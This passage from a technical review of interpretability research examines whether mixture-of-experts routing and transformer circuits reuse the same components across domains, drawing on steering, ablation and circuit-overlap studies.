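In all three models, sentences overlapped less when the word had different senses. The gap was widest in the middle layers and larger in larger models. But when a word's sense changes, the topic usually changes too. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports that, in a small model with 1,024 experts per layer, 86% of the experts differed between "bank" in a phrase about a muddy river and in one about a central bank. Rivers and finance are different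 domains, so domain clustering would also produce this difference.

Olson and colleagues also looked for experts that handle a style of reasoning. They recorded DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning as it tried to start a simulated reactor, and used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active on words such as "Wait", "probably" and "attempt". Tokens with this feature mostly went to the same few experts. Expressing doubt could be useful in any subject, so these experts might be reused across unrelated tasks. However, two of them, 89 and 138, also often processed words such as "reactor" and "microscope". All the text came from one simulated laboratory, so these may just be the experts that the model used most for that setting.

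### What the router can and can't respond to

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, first worked out which part of a token's hidden state can affect the choice of expert. Anything that becomes zero when the router multiplies the hidden state by its table of weights, $W$, has no effect. They therefore split the hidden state into two perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad W h_{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

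Suppose a hidden state has three numbers and the router's table has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The third number never affects a score. The hidden state (2, 1, 5) has a visible part (2, 1, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, 5), and the router would still select the same experts if the 5 were changed to 50. For real models, singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the two parts. A hidden state in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 numbers but the router produces only 128 scores, so at least 1,920 independent directions can't affect the scores.

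The blind part can still influence the output, because the selected experts receive the whole hidden state. It also influences later routing. Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which expert would score highest. Classifiers given the visible part were about 99% accurate for the current layer but only about 35% accurate for the next. Classifiers given the blind part were 65% to 75% accurate for the next layer.

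In six models, most of the information about a token's language, identity and position was in the blind part, especially in the middle layers. This would explain why translations converge there. The comparison is uneven, though, because the blind part is many times larger. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions. A random part of the same size might also contain little about a token's identity, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

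### Expert paths and the colon

Ye and colleagues then plotted the expert paths of 500 colons through Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording only the top-scoring expert in each layer. Some colons came before a data type in program code, some introduced a list and others separated hours from minutes. Colons with different uses followed visibly different routes through the 48 layers.

To see whether paths group tokens by meaning, the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that took identical paths through nine middle layers. With 32 experts per layer, about 35 trillion such paths are possible. One group contained "Exhibition", "Showcase" and Chinese words for an exhibition. Another contained "overseas" and two Chinese equivalents.

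They also tested whether the visible part of the hidden state was responsible. In each of the nine layers, they divided tokens into 32 clusters based on the visible part, the blind part or the whole hidden state, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster in every layer. They drew ten tokens from each of 100 groups per method. Groups based on the visible part averaged 4.3 different tokens out of ten, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. A group based on the blind part was therefore usually one word repeated ten times, while groups based on the visible part contained different words. The difference in size could also affect this result.

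Ye and colleagues say that paths group tokens by "semantic function", but most of their examples share a meaning or a topic. One group contains near-synonyms for exhibitions, and another contains "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat, which all relate to nutrition. A group of brand names does cross subjects, covering sportswear, computers and fast food, but these tokens share a category, and nothing indicates that the model performs the same operation on them. Better evidence for structural reuse would be a path that the model uses whenever it has to choose the next step in a sequence, in both recipes and installation guides.

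The colon experiment comes closer, because the three colons do different jobs. But they also appear in different surroundings. In the sample sentences, the data-type colons appear in program code, the list colons follow ordinary prose, and the clock-time colons have digits on both sides. The subject varies a little among the clock times, which come from both server logs and meeting notices, but a path that depended only on neighboring digits would look the same. A stricter comparison would put all three kinds of colon into similar text.

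### Forcing tokens onto a path

Even if tokens with different roles follow different paths, the choice of path might have little effect on what the model writes. Athmaram and colleagues tested this by overriding the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran examples of one kind of token through the model and found the most common top-scoring expert in each layer. These experts formed the target path. While the model was writing, they added a constant $s$ to the score of the target expert $j^*$ and left the other scores alone:

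$$\tilde r_{j^*} = r_{j^*} + s, \qquad \tilde r_j = r_j \;\text{ for } j \ne j^*.$$

They usually set $s$ to 8 and steered 16 middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. Because they didn't edit the hidden state directly, any change in the output had to start with the selection and weighting of experts.

Their clearest result came from the colon. In Python, a type such as "int" or "float" can follow a colon. When the researchers steered that colon onto the clock-time path, the share of digits in the model's output rose from 8.7% to 79.2%, compared with 1.8% when they applied the same constant to random experts. However, none of the four outputs they show is a clock time, and one is "188108824081". The path made the model write digits, but there is little sign that it made the model do what is needed to produce a valid time.

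They also tested whether a path could transfer a topic between languages. They built a path from Chinese words about religion and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path. The ratio was 12.4 for a separate list of religion words that they had not used to build the path. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so the model can't simply have been repeating the words used to build the path.

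### Does it matter which expert gets the extra weight?

Adding to an expert's score makes the router select it, but also gives it more weight than usual. Suppose seven experts have equal scores and the target's score is 3 lower. Adding 8 puts the target 5 ahead, and its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 7} \approx 0.95.$$

Without the intervention, the top-ranked expert has a weight of about 0.42. The intervention raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96. Any expert with that much weight might change the output, so Athmaram and colleagues compared the religion path with paths of experts that the model uses equally often, and with paths of experts whose outputs are equally large. They also tried lower weights.

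| Comparison | Probability of religion words | Probability of words on the separate list |
|---|---|---|
| Full steering, compared with random experts | 7.1 times | 12.4 times |
| Full steering, compared with equally common experts | 3.7 times | 7.4 times |
| Full steering, compared with experts with equally large outputs | 6.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Target weight of 0.42, compared with no steering | 3.45 times | 2.91 times, not significant |
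| Target weight of 0.125, compared with no steering | 0.95 times | Not reported |

Which experts are used clearly matters, since other experts with similar properties had a smaller effect. But the effect disappeared when the weight was 0.125, an equal share for each of eight experts. The actual weights were somewhat higher than the table shows, because the model rescales them after the researchers set them.

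Of the nine topics, steering in this way had strong effects for religion and money, a weak effect for law, and no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. The nature path made religion words more likely and nature words less likely. One possible explanation is that an expert handles several unrelated features, as *RouterInterp* argues, so promoting it for one feature could affect the others.

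The results also varied between models. Compared with a random path, religion words were 3.2 times as likely in Qwen1.5-MoE and 1.3 times as likely in OLMoE, but 0.2 times as likely in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

### From probabilities to written text

A path can change the probability of the next word without changing what the model writes. The religion path raised the probability of religion words from about 0.12% to 0.83%, but they remained unlikely. The money path made money words 3.6 times as likely to come next as a random path did, but they made up only about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than with the random path.

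Digits behaved differently, apparently because each digit makes another more likely. Steering only the first token raised the share of digits from 8.5% to 21%. Steering the first four raised it to 60%, not far below the 79% from steering every token. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that topic words don't reinforce themselves this way.

A study that examines only the written text could therefore miss a path's effect. For digits, it could also exaggerate the effect, because much of the change comes from the model continuing a pattern once it has started.

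These experiments are good evidence that expert paths influence format and topic, and that a path for a topic can work in more than one language. This supports the view that experts cluster by domain rather than by word. But religion is a topic, not a sub-problem, so a path for it doesn't show structural reuse. To test for that, researchers could build a path from recipes that involve ordering steps and apply it to software passages. If the path contained a shared ordering module, the model should get better at putting software packages in order rather than start writing about food.

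### Boosting experts for a subject

Improved accuracy is a more demanding test of boosting experts than a change in the model's words. Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts the models used much more often for English math problems than for general text. They then boosted those experts in the middle layers while the models solved math problems in ten other languages.

| Model | Experts promoted | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
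|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% |

A similar test with medical questions produced gains of about one point. Promoting experts outside the middle layers made the models worse, so these gains aren't just a general benefit of changing the routing. But the researchers tuned the method separately for each model, which could inflate such small gains.

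Bandarkar and colleagues also found no overlap between these subject experts and the experts that the models used much more often for other languages. The math experts may therefore do something useful in any language. That would be reuse across languages, but it doesn't show reuse across domains because all the problems were mathematical.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, reported much larger effects. They ranked experts by how often a model used them for a subject and how strongly they favored the tokens that mattered most to the model's predictions. They then tripled the router weight of the top-ranked math expert in each of ten models. On a tenth of the math questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, every model's accuracy improved, by between 3% and 45%.

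Do and colleagues conclude that every model has at least one math expert. But they didn't boost a random expert for comparison, so boosting a different expert might have produced the same gains. Their other results also give some reason for doubt. With 20 biology experts in gpt-oss-20b, multiplying the weights by 5 raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%. Multiplying them by 10 gave 77.0%, but so did reducing them to a tenth. If these experts contributed knowledge of biology, reducing their weights should have lowered accuracy. In gpt-oss-120b, boosting chemistry experts raised accuracy from 50.2% to 79.2%, but additional training and a rival steering method produced similar gains. The original model may have been failing for a reason largely unrelated to chemistry experts, such as not finishing its answers.

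### Removing experts

Boosting an expert shows what it can do when it has extra influence. Researchers have to remove the expert to find out whether the model normally needs it.

Athmaram and colleagues removed one naturally selected expert on the religion path, in one layer, and compared this with removing a similar expert off the path. The probability of religion words fell by 0.26 percentage points more when they removed the expert on the path, but the margin of error included zero.

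*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) provides a likely explanation. OLMoE uses eight experts per token in each layer. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight increased the average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and an increase of 0.083 means the model gives the correct next token about 8% less probability. In the last layer, removing seven experts increased the error by 0.431 nats, or about 35% less probability. Removing a single expert from an early layer may therefore have no visible effect even if the expert does a distinct job.

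Engmann and colleagues also tested whether routing records can predict which experts matter. For individual tokens in three models, they compared the effect of removing the active expert that ranked highest on a measure, such as how often the model uses it, with the effect of removing the one that ranked lowest. None of the four measures reliably predicted which removal would do more damage. An expert that dominates the routing record for two domains may therefore not be important to either.

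Ternovtsii and Bilak did find that suppressing a single geographic expert in their small model reduced the probability of geographic words by 23%, while suppressing a random expert had no effect. However, this control is weak because a random choice from 1,024 experts would rarely pick one that was active. Their experts are also extremely simple, each with one input direction and one output direction.

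Removing many experts at once partly avoids the problem of redundancy. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, did this in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. They identified 16 experts for each of three languages (Arabic, Chinese and Spanish) and three skills (math, code and general reasoning). They counted a group as a module if removing it damaged its own category more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as it damaged any other category of the same type.

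Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the prediction error by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by at most 0.43 on any other language. The Spanish group was borderline, since removing it raised the error by 1.29 nats on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic. The math group passed when the researchers used average prediction errors but failed when they allowed for statistical uncertainty.

The researchers appear to have removed experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next, so this choice could hide specialized groups whose members have different numbers in different layers.

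Salomone and colleagues also treat damage outside a category as evidence against modularity, but structural reuse predicts some such damage. When they removed the math group, the model correctly answered 4 fewer of 25 math questions and about 9 fewer of 80 MMLU-Pro questions. They suggest that math and general reasoning share computations. That is possible, but a general core would have the same effect, and MMLU-Pro itself contains math questions.

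### Experts that control a robot

Robot tasks have more obvious sub-problems, such as grasping an object, moving it and letting go. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (Shah, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot-control model with 16 experts to imitate demonstrations of the ten household tasks in LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The router picks an expert once for each short sequence of movements, and the model uses that expert in every layer. An expert can therefore specialize in a whole action, which a language model's expert can't do because it is confined to one layer.

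Some experts came to correspond to particular actions, although no one had labeled the actions. Expert A put objects in their final positions, such as when placing a coffee pot on a stove, a mug in a rack or another mug in a microwave. Expert B released objects and lifted the gripper. The router chose each of these two experts 35% to 45% of the time on the same five tasks and almost never on the others. Other experts were each specific to one task, and 6 of the 16 were mostly unused.

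Shah and colleagues then replaced the router's choice by hand. When the robot was near a mug, experts C and E made it grasp the mug, while expert B made it move away. They report that expert C made the robot grasp the mug in a task where the router had never selected C, which would suggest that C had a grasping skill that could work in a new context. But elsewhere they describe the router repeatedly choosing C and E in the same task, so it is unclear how new the context was. Two experts could make the robot grasp the mug, which also suggests some duplication. The test consists of a few examples without success rates, and the researchers say that experts sometimes do things unrelated to their apparent skill.

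This study still comes closer than the others to demonstrating structural reuse, because the shared unit is an action rather than a topic. Its main weakness is that the tasks are so alike. They use the same robot, similar scenes and many of the same kinds of object. A gripper holding a mug looks much the same whether the mug is going into a rack or a microwave, so the router could be selecting expert A because the images are similar rather than because the tasks share a sub-problem. Ordering the steps in recipes and software guides would be a harder test, because those steps have far less in common on the surface.

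## Circuit comparisons: whether two tasks run on the same parts of a model

Studies of experts start with a module and look for the tasks that use it. Researchers can also start with two tasks, find the parts of the model that each one needs, and compare those parts. The parts a task needs form its circuit, the subset of the model's components and connections that suffices for the task. The comparison works in models without experts too, and most of the research so far has used such models.

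### Finding a circuit

The main components of a language model are its attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its feed-forward networks. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to a later one.

Researchers find the edges that matter for a task by comparing two inputs that differ in one respect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses the example of verb agreement, where the clean input is "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", and the corrupted input is "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". A score $M$ measures how strongly the model's output favors the clean answer, for instance the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

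Suppose $M$ is 0.8 on the clean input and −0.7 on the corrupted one. In a test called activation patching, the researchers run the clean input again but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted input. If $M$ falls to 0.2, the edge carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If $M$ stays at 0.8, the edge probably doesn't. Weight masks delete weights, whereas patching changes only what passes between components.

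The corrupted input determines which behavior the circuit explains. A pair of recipes with the same ingredients but different prerequisites would reveal the edges that matter for ordering, while a pair with different ingredients would mostly reveal those that matter for food.

Even GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so testing them one at a time is slow. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. It estimates the importance of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

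$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \frac{k}{n}(x - x')\Big).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean input $x$ and the corrupted input $x'$. The loss $L$ is usually $-M$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss, meaning how much it changes when the input to $v$ changes slightly. The sum averages this slope over $n$ blends of the two inputs, and five blends are usually enough.

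A simple case shows why the blends are necessary. Suppose $M$ rises one for one with an edge's value until the value reaches 2, then stays flat. The value is 4 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, so replacing the clean value with the corrupted one lowers $M$ by 2. The slope at 4 is zero, so a method that used only that slope would estimate no effect. The average slope between 0 and 4 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 4 gives the correct effect of 2.

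The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit. To check it, the researchers run the clean input and corrupt every edge outside the circuit. If the model still behaves as it normally does on the task, the circuit is faithful.

### Two measures of sharing

Once researchers have a circuit for each of two tasks, they can count the edges the circuits share, or they can use one task's circuit to do the other task. With $E_A$ and $E_B$ for the edges in the circuits of tasks A and B, the two measures are

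$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}, \qquad F(A, B) = \frac{M_{A \leftarrow B} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard similarity, applied here to edges. Cross-task faithfulness, $F$, measures how well the circuit for task B does task A. $M_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the score on task A when every edge outside B's circuit is corrupted, and the other two scores come from the whole model. An $F$ of 1 means B's circuit does task A as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model on the corrupted input. $F$ can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

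The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the circuit for ordering recipe steps has edges 1 to 5, and the circuit for ordering software packages has edges 1 to 4 and edge 6. They share four of six edges, so the IoU is 0.67. On a recipe, the whole model scores 8 with the clean input and −2 with the corrupted one. The software circuit lacks edge 5, which carries the result to the output, so it scores only −1. Its faithfulness on recipes is (−1 + 2) / (8 + 2), or 0.1.

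Two circuits can also have low overlap even when one is faithful on the other's task. If the recipe circuit has only edges 1 and 2 and the software circuit has edges 1 to 10, the IoU is 0.2. The software circuit includes everything the recipe task needs, so it could have a faithfulness of 1 on recipes, while the recipe circuit could fail completely on software.

Hanna and colleagues found two pairs of tasks in GPT-2 Small that had similar circuit overlap but differed in how well one task's circuit worked on the other. In the first pair, one task was to name the country of a capital city, and the other was to name the category of an item, such as gems for diamonds. Their circuits had an IoU of 0.58, counting components rather than edges. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, probably because the category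 circuit was much larger. The second pair, two variants of a number-comparison task, had an IoU of 0.64, and each circuit worked well on the other's task. Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but much of that comes from pairs that share almost nothing or almost everything, and overlap predicts little for the pairs in between.

### A circuit for names and colors

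*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gave the first strong evidence that tasks that look unrelated share a circuit. The researchers studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the name task, Matthew and Robert are at school, Robert gives a ring to someone, and the model has to name the recipient, "Matthew". In the color task, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on a table, and the model has to give the color of the pencil.

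Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small does the name task. Some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name, and mover heads copy the name that remains. Merullo and colleagues found the same process in GPT-2 Medium, and a similar one for colors. The model detects that "pencil" occurs twice, but instead of inhibition heads it uses content gatherer heads, which indicate the object to look for. Mover heads then copy its color.

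Of the 32 most important heads in the two circuits combined, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. Only the name circuit had the three inhibition heads and the head that makes the repeated name less likely, and only the color circuit had the three content gatherers. Most of the shared heads had the same function in both tasks, which is stronger evidence of reuse than the count alone.

An intervention supported this account. GPT-2 Medium always preferred the right name, but it gave the right color only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active in the color task, but they spread their signal over all the colors, including the correct one. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the color circuit behave like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The later heads also responded as expected from the name circuit.

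This is good evidence for structural reuse on a small scale. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several items in the text and copy it, and the model uses mostly the same heads to do this for names and colors. But both tasks are short puzzles whose answer appears in the prompt, and copying is useful in almost any text, so the mover heads could belong to a general core. Merullo and colleagues point out that a published circuit for comparing years has almost nothing in common with the name circuit, which makes a core that serves every task less likely. The year-comparison circuit came from GPT-2 Small, however, so they didn't compare all three tasks in one model.

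### Overlap between unrelated tasks

A larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), shows why such comparisons are necessary. The researchers found circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they selected the top 10% of components. A task's circuit was the set of components selected for at least half of its examples.

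When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward networks, circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits. Fourteen were feed-forward networks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

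The result was the opposite for individual neurons, with circuits for different tasks sharing almost none, except for two sets of science questions from the same exam. Removing the neurons in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than removing those in another task's circuit. But the neurons also varied between examples of the same task. In a typical case, about 4% of the neurons selected for an example belonged to the task's circuit, compared with 89% of the larger components.

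Li and Subramani argue that studies such as Merullo and colleagues' can't distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. They are right that overlap alone can't show the difference, but the objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues' result, because they compared only attention heads, worked out what the heads do, and tested their account with an intervention. A study that reports only a high overlap between whole components lacks this evidence. As with experts, two tasks can share a feed-forward network but use different neurons inside it.

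The measured overlap also depends on how components are scored. When Li and Subramani used a second scoring method, its circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23 with the EAP-IG circuits for the same task. That was less than the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Researchers therefore have to use the same method and level of detail for every task they compare.

A shared head may also produce different outputs in different tasks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied heads whose output can be translated into words that describe the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head produced words such as "cities" when the model had to name a capital, and words about companies when it had to name a product's maker. Whether this is reuse depends on whether one describes the head as performing two unrelated functions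 or the single function of indicating the kind of answer the prompt calls for.

Yang and colleagues found more consistency when the task stayed the same and the prompt changed. On average, 73% of a task's heads of this type were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. Copying activity from either kind of prompt into one that contained only the item in question, such as "Japan", also helped the model do the task. Copying activity from a related task did not have the same effect, even though that task used some of the same heads. Checking what shared parts contribute, as well as whether they are active, can therefore distinguish tasks that would be grouped together based on overlap alone.

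### Arithmetic and language

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, October 2026) is the closest existing test of structural reuse in language models. The study varies a task's vocabulary separately from the ability the task requires, and includes two tasks from different domains that seem to share a sub-problem. The table lists its ten tasks.

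| Type | Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculate in digits | 2 × 1 + 3 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five |
| Arithmetic | Solve a word problem | A story about selling eggs | 18 |
| Conversion | Turn digits into words | 2 × 1 + 3 | two times one plus three |
| Conversion | Turn words into digits | two times one plus three | 2 × 1 + 3 |
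| Parsing | Find what to calculate first | 6 + 2 × 5 | 2 × 5 |
| Parsing | Find the main word of the innermost phrase | many students study | students |
| Language | Make a verb agree | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Language | Choose a pronoun | The mother cried because | she |
| Language | Name a category | roses, and other | flowers |

The conversion tasks control for vocabulary because they use the same expressions as the arithmetic tasks but require no calculation. If circuits depend on the input, converting 2 × 1 + 3 and calculating it should use similar circuits. If they depend on the ability, calculating in digits should use a circuit similar to the one for calculating in words.

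The parsing tasks test whether two domains share a sub-problem. The first two words form a phrase in "many students study", and the last two do in "students often study". Similarly, the first two numbers are grouped in 6 × 2 + 5, and the last two in 6 + 2 × 5. Some linguists have argued that sentences and arithmetic expressions share this kind of structure, and some experiments have found interactions between how people process the two.

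Kisako and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3, using 500 pairs of clean and corrupted inputs per task. They used EAP-IG to select the top 2.5% of edges for each task, then measured the IoU and cross-task faithfulness of every pair of tasks. The table shows faithfulness for six of the tasks in Qwen3-8B. Each column is a task, and each row is the circuit used to do it.

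| Circuit | Calculate, digits | Calculate, words | Digits to words | Parse expression | Parse sentence | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculate, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Digits to words | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parse expression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
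| Parse sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The two arithmetic circuits are almost interchangeable. The circuit for arithmetic written in words scored 0.61 on arithmetic written in digits, where the digits circuit itself scored 0.60. Their IoU was also relatively high, although overlap between tasks was generally low. Shared vocabulary can't explain this result, because the two versions use different symbols for numbers and operators. Both circuits were close to useless for verb agreement.

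The control for vocabulary is less clear. Turning digits into words requires no calculation, yet the circuit for it scored 0.48 on calculation, 80% of the calculation circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a fixed limit of 2.5% gives the conversion tasks more edges than they need. When they instead used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the conversion circuits did worse on other tasks, and arithmetic and language remained separate. The broad pattern also held when they doubled the limit to 5%.

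The word problems don't clearly show whether models reuse arithmetic in stories about everyday life. In Qwen3-8B, the digits circuit scored 0.80 on them, but the circuit for turning digits into words scored 0.78, so the transfer doesn't seem to depend on calculation. The models also solved only 11% to 37% of these problems.

Overall, circuits depended more on the ability a task required than on its vocabulary, and the tasks fell into broadly similar groups in all five models. This is evidence against clustering by vocabulary. It doesn't show reuse across domains, because calculating in digits and calculating in words are both arithmetic.

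### Two parsing tasks without a shared circuit

The parsing tasks do cross domains, and their circuits were not interchangeable. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for parsing sentences scored 0.18 on expressions, while the expression circuit scored 0.57. On sentences, the expression circuit scored 0.14 and the sentence circuit scored 0.69.

The other language tasks provide a baseline, since choosing a pronoun should not help with parsing an expression. Yet the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories scored between 0.31 and 0.35 on expressions, and all three did better than the sentence-parsing circuit in all five models. As Kisako and colleagues suggest, many circuits probably contain a few edges that help with almost any task, so a moderate score is not evidence that two tasks share a sub-problem.

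Part of this baseline depends on how answers are scored. The main experiment scored only the first token of the answer, so for 6 + 2 × 5 the model only had to rank "2" above "6". When the researchers scored the whole answer in Qwen3-8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories did worse on expressions, but the sentence-parsing circuit did not show the same drop.

Kisako and colleagues suspect that models may not parse expressions at all when doing arithmetic. Models might instead combine several terms at once, using memorized results or a collection of rules of thumb, as earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues suggests. For 2 × 12 + 3, one rule might indicate that the answer is odd and another that it lies between 20 and 30, without the model deciding to multiply first. Another possible explanation is that the model learned to parse separately in each domain.

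Their scores support this suspicion. If calculation included parsing, the calculation circuit should be good at parsing expressions. In Qwen3-8B it scored 0.36 on parsing, almost the same as the pronoun circuit's 0.35. The expression-parsing circuit scored 0.24 on calculation in digits, the same as the verb agreement circuit.

The design could also explain this result, though. Expressions such as 13 − 4 + 9 and 2 × 12 + 3 can be calculated correctly from left to right. With three numbers and three possible operators, precedence matters only when multiplication follows addition or subtraction, which is two of the nine combinations. Even if a model parsed every expression that required it, parsing would contribute little to a circuit averaged over all the examples.

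The parsing tasks also have shortcuts. Every expression contains exactly one multiplication sign, so the first token of the answer is always the number before that sign. Every sentence contains an adjective or an adverb, and the answer is the noun if there is an adjective and the verb if there is an adverb. A model could solve both tasks without grouping anything, using shortcuts that have little in common. In that case, the tasks might share a sub-problem only in the researchers' description of them.

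The lack of a shared circuit is weak evidence that the models duplicate structure, because nobody has shown that they parse in either task. Researchers testing for reuse have to check that a model solves a sub-problem such as parsing in both tasks before they can interpret a lack of sharing.

### Different mechanisms for one task

Even a single task may use more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the type of item. For pairs of variants that differed in one of these respects, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other. They counted a failure when the circuit did worse than that other variant's own circuit by more than chance could explain. The table combines results from three models.

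| Task | Circuits work both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names (who received the gift) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes (which object is in box D) | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs worked in both directions. In the box task, the prompt lists eight objects and their boxes, then ends with a question about one of the objects. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The wording and vocabulary were the same, and only the position of the answer changed.

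A one-way result can mean that one circuit includes the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the reverse was not true. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) similarly reports that, in models trained on protein sequences, a circuit for detecting approximate repeats also detects exact repeats, with a faithfulness above 1. Testing in only one direction could therefore miss sharing, or suggest that two tasks have identical mechanisms when one mechanism is part of the other.

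Edge overlap predicted these differences poorly. The median IoU was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways, 0.55 for those that worked one way and 0.45 for those that worked neither way.

Given these results, two domains should not have to match as closely to count as using the same circuit. If the circuits for two versions of the box task differ this much within one domain, a difference between cooking and software may have little to do with the domain. To find out, researchers would need to compare the drop between domains with the drop between variants within each domain.

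Rai and colleagues also found that mixing tasks can make them appear to share more structure than they do. They combined addition and the box task in one dataset and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was mostly a union of the two. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither.

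A researcher who pooled recipes and installation guides could make the same mistake, because a single circuit might order steps well in both domains and still contain a separate mechanism for each. Finding a circuit for each domain separately, then testing each one on the other domain, avoids the problem.

Rai and colleagues propose another remedy, grouping the examples by their edge scores before looking for circuits. In the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using labels. For the remaining pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method may therefore detect two clearly different mechanisms but miss partial sharing.

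### Neurons that specialize in types of reasoning

The largest comparison covers 46 tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) divided them into language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, because different networks in the human brain support these abilities. In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, they used a method related to EAP-IG to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

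The average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks of the same type and 3.0% for two tasks of different types. Every task has the same number of selected neurons, so two tasks of the same type shared about 23% of their selected neurons, and two tasks of different types shared about 6%. Most of the important neurons were therefore specific to a task, even within a type.

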